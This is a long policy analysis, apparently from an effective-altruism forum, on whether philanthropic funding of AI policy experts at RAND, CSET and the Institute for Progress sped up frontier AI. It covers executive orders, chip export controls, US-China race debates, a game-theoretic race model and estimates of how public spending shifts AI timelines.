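Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) records another $10.5 million in October, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. The two gifts make up the $16 million Cruz cited in his letter. But the second is dated the month Biden signed the order, so it can hardly have paid for testimony in September, and it probably paid for little of the drafting. The argument that money bought this influence therefore depends mainly on the first $5.5 million.

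Matheny put the October gift towards a policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research on emerging technology. Open Philanthropy (2024) said it made a later gift of $2.5 million because it had been impressed by his work in the intelligence community, at CSET and in the White House. Open Philanthropy also gave $6 million that he allocated to RAND's centre on technology and security policy, which Alstott came to direct. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025) lists a further $2.5 million that May. These five gifts total $27 million.

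The funder was backing people who already had influence and could have got a White House meeting without its money. The Washington Examiner makes a related point about CSET: donors often support people who already agree with them, so a tie to a donor does not show that the donor dictated anyone's views. The money could, however, buy staff time. A White House office that has to produce 36 pages on a technical subject will welcome a usable draft, and a think tank can write one faster with a new grant.

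RAND therefore probably changed some of the details in section 4, but it seems rather less likely that the grants did. It seems less likely still that the order would have had no reporting rules without RAND, since the administration was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic on voluntary testing. In the chain from grant to frontier, *p₂* looks high for RAND and *p₁* looks low. For Horizon, *p₁* looks fairly high and *p₂* is very uncertain.

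### What became of the order

Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had 90 days from signing to impose the reporting rules, so if it met the deadline, they lasted just under a year. In a December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called his predecessor's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry", a description that doesn't fit a reporting requirement well.

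Rescinding an executive order undoes some of its effects more easily than others. A company can stop sending reports the same day, but a researcher who got a visa faster because of the order is still in the country, and someone who trained under one of its programmes still has those skills. A donor who pays for advice on monitoring by executive order is therefore supporting a policy that a later president can easily end, while the effects of measures that speed AI up may persist after the order is rescinded. This supports the critics' case, but it only matters if the order brought in many researchers whom frontier companies needed.

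Some of the monitoring has come back under Trump. On 2 June 2026 he signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that sets up a classified process for deciding which models have dangerous hacking abilities and asks developers to voluntarily give the government early access to them for up to 30 days. The order covers cyber security rather than AI safety in general, and it does not require licensing. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which is a firmer step than anything in Biden's reporting rules.

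This bears on what would have happened without EA-linked advice. Trump's allies had been attacking effective altruism for months, and the administration still arrived at government review of frontier models once it was alarmed by what they could do. Some monitoring would therefore probably have come by 2026 whatever RAND had written in 2023. On that reading, the advisers of 2023 helped to bring it forward by about two and a half years and to make it compulsory, for a year. (It is possible that people with EA-linked funding helped with the 2026 order as well, in which case the comparison is less clean.)

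The 2026 order also provides evidence of competing influence. Trump had planned to sign a stronger version in May. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) names David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as key figures in lobbying him not to. Two weeks later he signed a weaker one. Earlier drafts had provided for 90 days of early access and the final version provided for 30, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026). This is unusually clear evidence of influence, because the text changed after the lobbying and two of the people who lobbied are named. Nobody has produced evidence as clear for a policy fellow. That may be partly because a fellow's influence is less visible, but a president who listens to billionaires can also undo in two weeks what a committee's staff have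 worked on for a year.

Like Biden's order, Trump's policy pushed both for and against faster AI development. Three days after signing the June order, he issued a memorandum on accelerating the development and use of AI for national security.

### Paying for faster data centres

Some EA-linked money has gone to people who openly want to build faster. The clearest case is the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that supports both government testing of AI and quicker construction. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* (2021) records a grant of $2,215,000 over eighteen months for research and advocacy on subjects such as immigration and scientific research. Open Philanthropy (2023) then recommended three grants for general support, worth $9,341,660 over three years, which IFP could spend on whatever it liked. That period had not ended when IFP published its plan for data centres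 in early 2025. All of these grants came from Open Philanthropy's programme on innovation policy rather than the one on risks from AI.

The Institute for Progress proposed "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build AI clusters using at least 5 gigawatts of power. That is as much as several nuclear power plants produce, and about 50 times the size of the largest AI clusters at the time. The government would survey federal land for suitable sites, shorten environmental reviews, help finance power plants, and use emergency powers to move data centres to the front of the queue for turbines and transformers. A White House official would coordinate these efforts.

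In return, companies would have to protect their models from theft. IFP argued that no company would do this properly by itself, because one that spent time and money defending against Chinese state hackers would fall behind rivals that didn't. Linking security to permits would make it worthwhile for all of them. Going by IFP's figures, this seems to give the government a lot to bargain with. IFP estimated that an advanced chip in a data centre cost about $11,250 a year and the electricity to run it only about $552. A company would lose much more by leaving chips without power than by paying a high electricity bill, so it should accept a good many conditions to get power sooner.

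The conditions would require operators to meet the strictest level of the Pentagon's security certification for contractors, restrict each user to the data and tools their job required, and follow federal standards for secure software and hardware. IFP thought that even these measures would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, and wanted intelligence agencies to help screen staff and test the defences. It criticised the order Biden had issued that January for setting security requirements that were too weak, but also for lacking a comprehensive plan for faster permits and insisting on clean energy.

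These conditions mostly deal with theft and sabotage. A company could meet them and still train a model that was dangerous even if nobody stole it, because the permit would not depend on the results of any safety test. IFP has called for government testing in other work, but did not make it a condition here. The zones could therefore appeal to someone who mainly fears that a rival state will steal a powerful model, but for someone who mainly fears the model itself, they would bring training runs forward and improve security without requiring evidence that the model is safe.

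IFP took the plan to people who worry about AI risk as well as to the Trump administration. Datta presented it in *Compute in America* at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and argued that the main obstacle was litigation over permits rather than a shortage of energy. He gave the example of a power line in the Midwest that took a decade to approve.

It is much harder to show that IFP changed anything. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called building data centres a national security imperative, and the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports more than $500 billion of investment in them over the following year. But some of the richest companies in the world wanted the same thing and could ask for it themselves, so faster permits are weak evidence of IFP's influence. The security conditions would be better evidence, because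 companies had no particular reason to request them. If federal permits began to require the certifications on IFP's list, it would be reasonable to give IFP some of the credit. If the government sped up permits without imposing the conditions, a donor who had supported the bargain for the sake of security would have helped make the case for faster permits without getting the security she wanted.

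IFP is a good example of EA-linked donors funding advocacy for faster AI, but not of a safety grant that backfired. Open Philanthropy knew it was paying for innovation policy, and the people it paid were open about what they wanted.

### What specialists thought in 2022

Because records of influence are patchy, donors have also asked specialists which policies and activities are worth funding. Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which went to 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses. Rethink Priorities chose people it believed were knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the distant future. It asked them how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing the risk of AI accidents but less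 specific than a particular project. It also asked for their overall plan for getting through the development of advanced AI, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and when they expected advanced AI to arrive.

Rethink Priorities kept the ratings out of the public post and put them in a folder with a policy on sharing them. Readers of the announcement's forum version, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023), at first had to request access. In July 2023, MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because he had changed his mind about the balance of risks and benefits, and partly because so many people had asked for access that he had reached the limit on individual invitations.

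The ratings for government expertise are opinions from a time when Congress had barely begun to think about frontier models. The survey took place around the time ChatGPT was released, before Biden's order, its repeal and Trump's version of it. Fewer than half of those invited replied, and many people in the small community they came from work for organisations that the survey's sponsor funds. Respondents who thought a fellowship harmful would have been making a forecast about officials they had mostly never met.

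## Whether AI expertise in government feeds a race with China

An expert who convinces officials that America is racing China could speed up AI far more than one who helps write a visa rule. Officials who fear losing the race may fund faster AI development themselves, which would give China a reason to do the same.

In November 2024 some effective altruists thought this had begun. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as humans at every cognitive task. The commission is a bipartisan advisory body, and its twelve members backed the recommendation unanimously. The report called for multi-year government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also called for the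 Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, so that manufacturers would have to fill those orders first. Both measures would add directly to the frontier companies' capital and compute.

The first of the commission's ten main recommendations was to race to AGI. The fourth was to add in-house experts and a new fellows programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency. The commissioners evidently saw no conflict between racing and building policy capacity.

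### The argument on the EA Forum

Ben West had sometimes thought it silly and self-important to worry that talking about AI's power might start an arms race, because he doubted defence leaders would listen to "random internet charity nerds". On the day the commission published its report, he wrote in *Ben_West's Quick takes*, his short notes on the EA Forum, that defence leaders were listening after all.

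His example was *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner had published that June. Aschenbrenner had helped run the FTX Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, and then worked on AI safety at OpenAI. He argued that whoever led on superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. Jan Kulveit thought it plausible that publishing the essay had by itself done enough harm to make effective altruism's total impact negative. A user called JWS replied that many effective altruists disagreed with the essay and that Aschenbrenner now ran an investment firm, so it was unclear who "we" were.

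Michael Dickens thought the commission had failed to listen to effective altruists, or had heard only the parts it liked. He believed the overwhelming majority of people working on AI safety considered arms races bad and worried most about AI that humans could not control. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, was less sure this was true of those in Washington. He had heard that many policy people close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish on China for years. He called this a rumour, put the chance that it was true at about 50/50 and asked the people concerned to state their positions. He guessed that a "large-ish fraction" of EA policy people would have pushed for something like the commission's proposal, or at least not resisted it much.

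Habryka suspected that most of them had adopted these views after spending time in Washington, where people are penalized for sounding friendly to China. It is especially hard to argue there that AI will be very powerful but that nobody needs to hurry to beat China to it. If he is right, someone who fears a race could gradually learn to argue for one during a fellowship. A user called AGB had a simpler explanation. AGB remembered "we need to beat China" as the mainstream view in EA just before ChatGPT came out, and thought opinion in Washington may have lagged behind. AGB cited a 2022 essay in which Scott Alexander called China the biggest problem for anyone hoping to slow AI through regulation. West remembered those years differently, and nobody in the thread had a survey to settle the question.

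One pseudonymous commenter, Dicentra, defended CSET. Dicentra said that CSET was known under its founding director, Jason Matheny, for opposing escalation, and that its early research showed Chinese AI was less advanced than people in Washington believed. According to Dicentra, effective altruists took part in that work because they thought it was true and that exaggerated fears were making an arms race more likely. Habryka agreed that Helen Toner, who now runs CSET, had written a lot against hawkishness. But he considered export controls on chips and chip-making equipment a central example of hawkishness and a natural forerunner of the commission's proposal. Dicentra thought the controls were harder to classify, since they set China back without directly moving the United States towards AGI.

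Part of the disagreement is about how bad it would be for China to get there first. Suppose an American race raises the chance of an AI catastrophe by *x* and lowers the chance that China gets a working superintelligence first by *y*. Let *e* be how bad that Chinese victory would be, on a scale where the catastrophe counts as 1. Racing is worthwhile only if

*e × y > x*.

With the invented values *x* = 0.05 and *y* = 0.10, someone should race if they set *e* at 1 but not if they set it at 0.2. Habryka thought many EA policy people put *e* near 1, though he did not. Dickens found such a high value unreasonable because China's values presumably include people existing and having mostly good experiences, and Habryka agreed. Better forecasts of Chinese AI would only help to estimate *y*, not to decide how high *e* should be.

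### Who persuaded the commissioners

The commission heard 59 expert witnesses in 2024. Dickens looked through the list for groups with EA links and found only CSET, which gave two testimonies. He skimmed them and thought their tone vaguely favoured a race, but saw no claims that clearly encouraged one. David Mathers searched the report for Aschenbrenner's name and didn't find it, but pointed out that this proves little.

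Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues. He urged them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time and that the intelligence agencies might not warn them. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, he acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. He may have read Aschenbrenner, but he could have given the same explanation without doing so, since officials have made similar arguments about many earlier technologies.

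Even if the essay did inspire him, that is little evidence for donors about fellowships or think tanks, because Aschenbrenner published it himself. It would be a reason to worry about publicising AI's power, which people can do without a policy grant. Companies also have their own motive for talking about a race. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026), an opinion piece in a socialist magazine, argues that Silicon Valley uses the contest with China to protect itself from attempts to limit its power. Jacobin is hostile to the industry, but the motive it describes is real enough, and a think tank's talk of a race adds less when rich companies are already promoting the idea.

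### From CSET's papers to the chip controls

EA-linked people were much more involved in export controls than in the Manhattan Project proposal. Jacob Davis made the case against them in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), which Habryka quoted at length in the forum thread. Habryka said the article seemed quite biased and wrong in places, but that some of the basics matched what he had heard.

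Davis begins with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and Matheny was a member. It recommended that the United States stay "at least two generations ahead of China" in advanced chips. Davis dates this recommendation to 2019, but it comes from the commission's final report of March 2021, nineteen months before the controls rather than three years.

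The same final report called for civilian spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and Congress never came close to that. The government therefore acted more on the commission's proposals for holding China back than on its most expensive proposal for advancing American AI. It is also hard to treat the commission as an EA project, because Schmidt had spent years running Google and didn't need longtermism to want American technology to lead.

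The link to CSET is closer. In 2020 two of its researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* with the Brookings Institution. They wanted the United States and its allies to restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips, so that China would have to keep buying the chips from democracies. In September 2020 Matheny urged Congress to adopt multilateral controls on this equipment. Khan argued for chip controls before the Senate in March 2021 and joined the National Security Council staff the next month. Matheny worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022. These facts are on the public record, and they mean that people from an EA-funded think tank worked in or near the offices that would consider the policy.

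On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of much of the equipment for making advanced chips. Its reasons included China's use of supercomputers for weapons design and surveillance, a rationale Davis thought could have come straight from a CSET paper. In a follow-up article for Jacobin, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), he wrote that the movement's most serious danger was its part in economic hostility towards China.

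But Washington was already moving in this direction. The first Trump administration blacklisted Huawei in 2019, the year CSET opened. It also pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and in 2020 it restricted sales to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Davis himself notes that many commentators credit the 2022 controls to ordinary protectionists and China hawks. A few weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips.

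Some new controls would very likely have come without CSET, but its people probably helped focus them on AI and chip-making machines, and may have made them happen sooner. That is a large effect for a think tank. This influence and RAND's drafts for Biden's executive order are the best evidence that EA-funded experts have shaped a major AI policy.

Toner doesn't think the policy turned out as it should have. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of the EA-linked careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in September 2025, she said there had been very little agreement on what the controls were for. "China bad" was one of the few things American politicians agreed on, so they could support a measure that hurt China without deciding how to tell whether it worked. She thought the sound case was for restricting equipment, but officials later concentrated on the chips themselves and implemented the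 equipment controls poorly. CSET's experts had identified a way to put pressure on China, but they did not decide what the government would use it for.

### How chip controls affect the frontier

While American companies lead, controls on China affect acceleration only if they change what those companies do.

Chip export controls could slow the leading AI companies by making them less worried about being overtaken. A company with a two-year lead can spend three months on safety tests more easily than one with a two-month lead. Lost sales in China also leave American chipmakers with less money to develop their next products.

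They could also give the leaders more chips. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and other newly restricted destinations had brought in 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If a fixed supply of chips had gone 20% to those buyers, diverting all of it elsewhere would give the remaining buyers

*0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 25%*

more. This is an upper limit, because Nvidia went on selling weaker chips to China for some time, and because factories would have expanded to meet Chinese demand. But Dicentra's point that the controls don't advance American AI holds only if the chips China could not buy did not simply go to American companies that were short of them.

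China's response could matter more in the long run. If China cannot buy chips, it has strong incentives to fund its own chip industry and to find methods that use compute more efficiently. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published such methods, American companies could use them on much larger clusters. Export controls can also make a race more politically acceptable, because they lead each side to expect hostility and reduce the trade that both would lose in a crisis.

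The evidence that export controls hold China back is fairly good, though the size of the gap between Chinese and American models changes. DeepSeek released its R1 model about three months after OpenAI's o1, and observers declared the gap almost closed. By September 2025 Toner put it at around nine months, perhaps more, because OpenAI had since released models that no Chinese company had matched. She thought export controls had made it very difficult for Chinese companies to get as much compute as their American competitors. Three months later, DefenseScoop (2025) reported a Pentagon assessment that China had been catching up in generative AI, but the assessment described progress made in 2024, so it does not contradict her.

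In September 2026 Xiaomi reported that its best model scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* that this was ahead of the other leading openly released models. Artificial Analysis gave the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58. The two scores do not look like parity, though the difference between them can't be converted into a lead in months.

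Chip production appears to be the main constraint. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Toner also thinks China exaggerates its output for strategic gain. Inflated figures could persuade Washington that the controls have failed and that it may as well sell China the chips. She rejects the claim that China would supply the Gulf states with chips if America didn't, arguing that China can't make enough.

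So the controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, as CSET's researchers wanted. Whether they have moved the frontier depends on how the leaders react, and the American government has not behaved as if controls naturally lead to a race. President Trump's administration wanted American AI to win, yet in December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a much better chip than China could then buy legally.

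### A model in which information makes a race more dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described a simple race to build powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It works like this:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, *c*, anywhere between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more to the result than taking risks.
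2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for full precautions.
3. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins and builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at *1 − e*. Here *e* is enmity. It plays the same part as the *e* that measured how bad a Chinese victory would be.

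Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the other will do. With two teams, the answer depends on what they know. If neither knows any capability, even its own, both choose *μ/2e*. If each knows only its own, it chooses *c/(1 + e)*. If both know both capabilities, the leader chooses its lead divided by *e*, because with any more safety the laggard would gain by cutting corners and overtaking. (None of these can go above 1.)

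The chance of disaster then comes out as follows for two invented pairs of values.

| Enmity and importance of skill | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, each increase in knowledge raises the danger, which surprised Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A team that knows nothing chooses its precautions for an average contest, whereas two teams that know they are evenly matched both cut their precautions almost to zero. This result does not hold in every case, since in the second row the danger is lower when teams also know about their rival than when they know only their own strength.

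The averages also hide the difference that matters most for CSET, between learning that a rival is far behind and learning that it is close. Suppose *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 and the leader has a capability of 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If both then learn that the rival has 0.2, the lead is 1.0 and the leader can take full precautions. If they learn that the rival has 1.1, the lead is 0.1 and so is the safety level. Research showing that China was far behind should therefore have reduced the danger, but an honest adviser would also have to report it if China had nearly caught up, and that news would increase the danger.

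Washington's reaction to DeepSeek resembles the second case. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the news had come at a helpful time because the administration was considering tighter export controls. He said he was not worried about the lack of AI regulation and would worry more if America were "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* reaches the opposite conclusion about information. It argues that a country unsure of its rival's strength prepares for the worst case, so more exchange is generally better. In the 1950s, American experts believed the Soviet Union had stockpiled intercontinental missiles, and they led a sprint to catch up. A 1961 intelligence estimate showed that the Soviets had only four when the sprint began, compared with about forty American ones.

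Both views can be right because they assume different kinds of ignorance. In the model, a team with no information still knows the correct odds and assumes an average rival, whereas American officials in the 1950s assumed a frightening one. Kuiken's advice to assume that China could surprise everyone looks more like the missile gap than the model, so more information about China's actual progress would probably have helped the commissioners of 2024.

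The model leaves out much that governments can do, such as negotiating, inspecting each other's work and restricting each other's chips. Its teams choose their precautions only once, those precautions always slow them down, and the first team to finish takes the only prize. The model shows teams giving up safety in order to win, but not how many months earlier the AI arrives as a result, so it supports the fear of recklessness better than it supports any estimate of acceleration.

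### Competition without a finish line

Toner disputes that there is a single prize to win. She is happy to say that the United States competes with China on AI, but she objects to calling it a race, because a race has a finish line and coming second is worthless. That picture would be accurate if the first AI that could improve itself pulled permanently ahead of all others. She thinks it at least as plausible that AI systems will keep getting better and spread through many uses, with no moment at which one country wins. Officials who are certain that they are in a winner-take-all race will accept risks that make little sense in a long competition.

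She also doubts that China's leaders expect AGI soon, although some Chinese companies do. Ben Millwood, who said he was no expert, wrote in a note on the forum page of *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* that his impression was that China cared mainly about its own security and territory and had little interest in global domination for its own sake. If they are right, an American crash programme to beat China to AGI might prompt China to start racing.

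The risk of theft is another reason not to hurry. Toner told Wiblin that the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its most advanced models. A lead is worth less if theft can quickly erase it, and each model that American companies rush out gives China another one to steal.

Yet almost anyone who wants something from Congress can use the competition with China, including people who want AI to slow down. The Center for AI Policy, whose draft law Dickens admired, argued in *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) that America could not "truly win" the arms race until it could make AI reliably pursue American goals. It compared an AI that nobody can control to a missile that explodes on the launch pad, and argued that China would gain nothing by building one first. The group therefore recommended strong precautions and mandatory outside evaluations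 for the most advanced models.

The argument is sound if one accepts that the AI would be uncontrollable. An official who doubts this may still remember the arms race and conclude that America should build faster and leave the control problem to the engineers. The Center for AI Policy wrote that AI safety does not trade off against geopolitical power in the long run, but officials often make decisions based on the short run, when a mandatory evaluation can delay a release.

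CSET also used competition with China to argue for skilled immigration, which could speed up AI more directly. Toner recalled that in 2019 most people in Washington saw skilled immigration as good for the economy but bad for national security, because foreigners might steal secrets or take their training home. Some of CSET's earliest work showed that immigrants were also a security advantage, because America can make up for China's much larger domestic workforce by attracting talent from everywhere else. But Trump's immigration policies have gone against this advice, so the advice can't have sped up frontier AI much in recent years.

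### From alarm to talks

Attention to AI's power can also lead governments to talk to each other, but in 2025 Toner said that the American and Chinese governments were "barely talking at all". The United States usually wanted to talk more, so China could ask for something in return for attending. American diplomats were also sceptical of talks. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that China would stop stealing companies' trade secrets, and the consensus is that the theft resumed within months.

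At the first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in 2024, having experts on only one side was not enough for a detailed conversation. Toner said the United States sent some of its best AI policy people, ready for such a conversation, while China sent diplomats who specialised in handling Americans and knew almost nothing about AI.

EA-linked donors have tried to help both sides by funding unofficial meetings of scientists, former officials and other experts. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 for a dialogue on military AI at the Brookings Institution and €115,000 for meetings on AI and biological risks. It hopes that participants will take accurate information home and that some meetings will lead to official talks, as the Pugwash conferences between Western and Soviet scientists helped to do during the Cold War. It also considered the worry that such meetings could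 speed up the race by drawing attention to AI, but answered that both governments already knew what AI might do for them.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Nobody has shown that EA-funded experts or the unofficial meetings led to the agreement, and it doesn't oblige either country to slow down. But it is evidence against the claim that convincing leaders of AI's power can only make them race. The next exchange is due by November and should make clear whether China is sending people who know the subject this time.

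## How much government policy can change the pace of frontier AI

Some effective altruists think that funding policy expertise does little to speed up frontier AI, even when it changes policy, because private companies already spend so much on AI that a government can add very little. The Forethought author who answered Dickens made this argument about federal contracts. It is at least as plausible for research grants, but much weaker for permits and electricity.

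### How much private companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $720–740 billion in 2026 on data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. The 2026 total is nearly three times the 2024 total, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). At $725 billion a year, the four companies spend about $2 billion a day.

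Few policies that a fellow might work on involve this much money. Kraprayoon, whose memo asked for more research on testing and securing AI, proposed a government fellowship with its own research grants for about $40 million a year, which the four companies spend in half an hour. The $675 million of federal AI contracts that Brookings counted up to August 2023 would cover about eight hours of their spending. Even the $32 billion that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted for civilian AI research in 2026 would cover only 16 days.

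Companies also adjust to what governments do. If the government pays for something a company was going to buy anyway, the company can spend its own money on something else. If a state refuses a permit, the company looks for a site elsewhere. A government therefore has to do something very large, or something companies can't work around, to speed up or slow down frontier AI. If this argument is right, most policies meant to slow AI would probably achieve little, which removes a reason to provide the funding as well as a reason to fear it.

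The comparison is slightly unfair to governments, because much of the $725 billion pays for cloud services and running existing models. A public programme that spent all its money on training could affect the pace of frontier AI more than its share of the total suggests.

### From extra compute to an earlier date

A simple formula converts extra compute into time. Let the compute used in the largest training runs grow by a factor *g* each year, so that after *t* years it is *gᵗ* times today's level. A policy that raises it once by a fraction *x* makes it *(1 + x)gᵗ* instead. Developers then reach any given level earlier by the time that ordinary growth would have taken to supply the extra compute, which is

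*ln(1 + x) / ln(g)* years.

If *g* is 5, a 1% rise in compute gains about 2 days, a 10% rise about 22 days, and a doubling about five months. The worked example near the start of this discussion, in which one policy moved the frontier by 60 days, was generous because a gain that large takes a 30% rise in compute. That would cost more than $200 billion a year if compute rises in proportion to the four companies' spending.

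The table applies the formula to sums of public money, on the favourable assumption that all of it buys frontier compute at the prices the companies pay.

| Public money | Time gained if all $725 billion serves frontier training | Time gained if a tenth of it does |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million (Kraprayoon's fellowship and grants) | 18 minutes | 3 hours |
| $675 million (federal AI contracts up to August 2023) | 5 hours | 2 days |
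| $32 billion (the commission's target for civilian research) | 10 days | 12 weeks |

None of these programmes was meant to train frontier models, so the real gains would be smaller. But the bottom row shows that whether the effect is negligible depends on how much the government spends. A government that spent tens of billions of dollars a year on training could bring the frontier forward by weeks or months, and the "Manhattan Project-like program" that commissioners recommended to Congress in 2024 might have been that large.

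The formula leaves out better algorithms. If these triple what developers get from the same compute every year, effective compute grows by a factor of 15 a year rather than 5, and a 10% rise in hardware gains only 13 days. But a new method that cuts the compute needed for a given result by 10% gains about as much as an 11% rise in hardware. A small research grant could fund the work to find such a method, though it would speed up AI only by the time the companies would have taken to find it themselves.

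The formula also treats the rise as a single event. Raising the growth factor from 5 to 5.5 would gain about 20 days in every year the increase lasted, so a modest change to a lasting constraint can matter more than a large one-off payment. The formula also assumes that developers can turn money into working compute, which they can't do without chips and electricity.

### Whether research grants attract private money

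Public research money could do more than the table suggests if it led companies to spend more of their own. Economists call this crowding in. The opposite is crowding out, when public money replaces money that companies would otherwise have spent.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) looked for both effects in defence research. One of their datasets covers 26 industries in 26 OECD countries from 1987 to 2009. The other covers French firms from 1980 to 2015, about 12,500 of which appear in more than one year.

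Governments choose which industries to support, so comparing industries that got more public money with those that got less would be misleading. Governments may favour struggling industries, which makes grants look less effective than they are, or thriving ones, which makes grants look more effective. Moretti and his co-authors avoided this problem by using changes in national defence research budgets. These budgets rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks, which have little to do with any one industry's prospects, and the changes affect aerospace much more than textiles. For each country and year, the economists multiplied the defence research budget by the share an industry would usually receive, based on American and French patterns. They used this prediction to isolate the part of public funding that industry conditions had not caused, and then measured private research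 spending a year later.

In the 2020 revision of the paper, a 10% rise in public research funding for an industry raised its private research spending by about 5%. The estimated elasticity was 0.518 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.12 to 0.92), which at average spending levels means $6 of extra private research for each extra public dollar. The estimate for individual French firms was much smaller, at 0.119, or €0.85 for each extra euro, and its confidence interval just includes zero. The 2019 version gave a lower figure, a 4.3% increase in private research spending for a 10% rise in public defence research, according to ITIF (2019), a Washington technology think tank. Moretti and colleagues published the paper in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025.

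The $6 figure is easy to misuse because it comes from an estimated relationship between percentages, so the result in dollars depends on how much private money an industry already spends. In American aerospace, where the government paid for much of the research, the same elasticity implies only 64 cents of private money per public dollar. Frontier AI is at the other extreme. Suppose public research funding for it were $5 billion a year (an invented figure) and private companies' capital spending responded like the research spending in the study. Another $500 million of public money would then bring in about $38 billion from the companies, or $75 for each public dollar. That is very hard to believe, and the estimate was not meant for an industry like this.

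Moretti and colleagues suggest three reasons why public research funding can increase private research spending, an effect called crowding in. Public money can pay for laboratories and training that also serve private projects, the research it funds can help other firms, and it can relieve firms that have trouble raising money. The second reason applies to AI, at least when researchers publish their methods. The first and third looked weak while the largest companies could pay for whatever they wanted to build out of their own profits.

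Finance has since tightened. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and took in $542.9 billion from their operations. This was the first time since 2011 that their capital spending exceeded their operating cash, according to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). In their latest quarter, only Microsoft covered its capital spending from operating cash. In a November survey reported in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big builders to announce a spending cut within six months.

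A loan guarantee or a large contract would matter more if investors forced such a cut, because it could replace the lost private money. Investors haven't forced a cut large enough to show up in the four companies' plans. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies that summer, and none planned to reduce their AI budgets.

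Extra public money could instead crowd out private research if few people can do frontier work, because it would mostly raise their pay or take them from private projects. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, reports that the median software engineer at leading AI companies earns more than $500,000 and that Meta has reportedly offered packages worth up to $1.5 billion. This pay suggests that the most sought-after people are in very short supply.

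The study gives good reason to doubt that public research simply replaces private research, but it is a poor basis for predicting how fast AI will advance. A reasonable guess is that grants of the size policy fellows usually propose would bring frontier AI forward by hours, and they are very unlikely to do so by weeks.

### Public computing and government contracts

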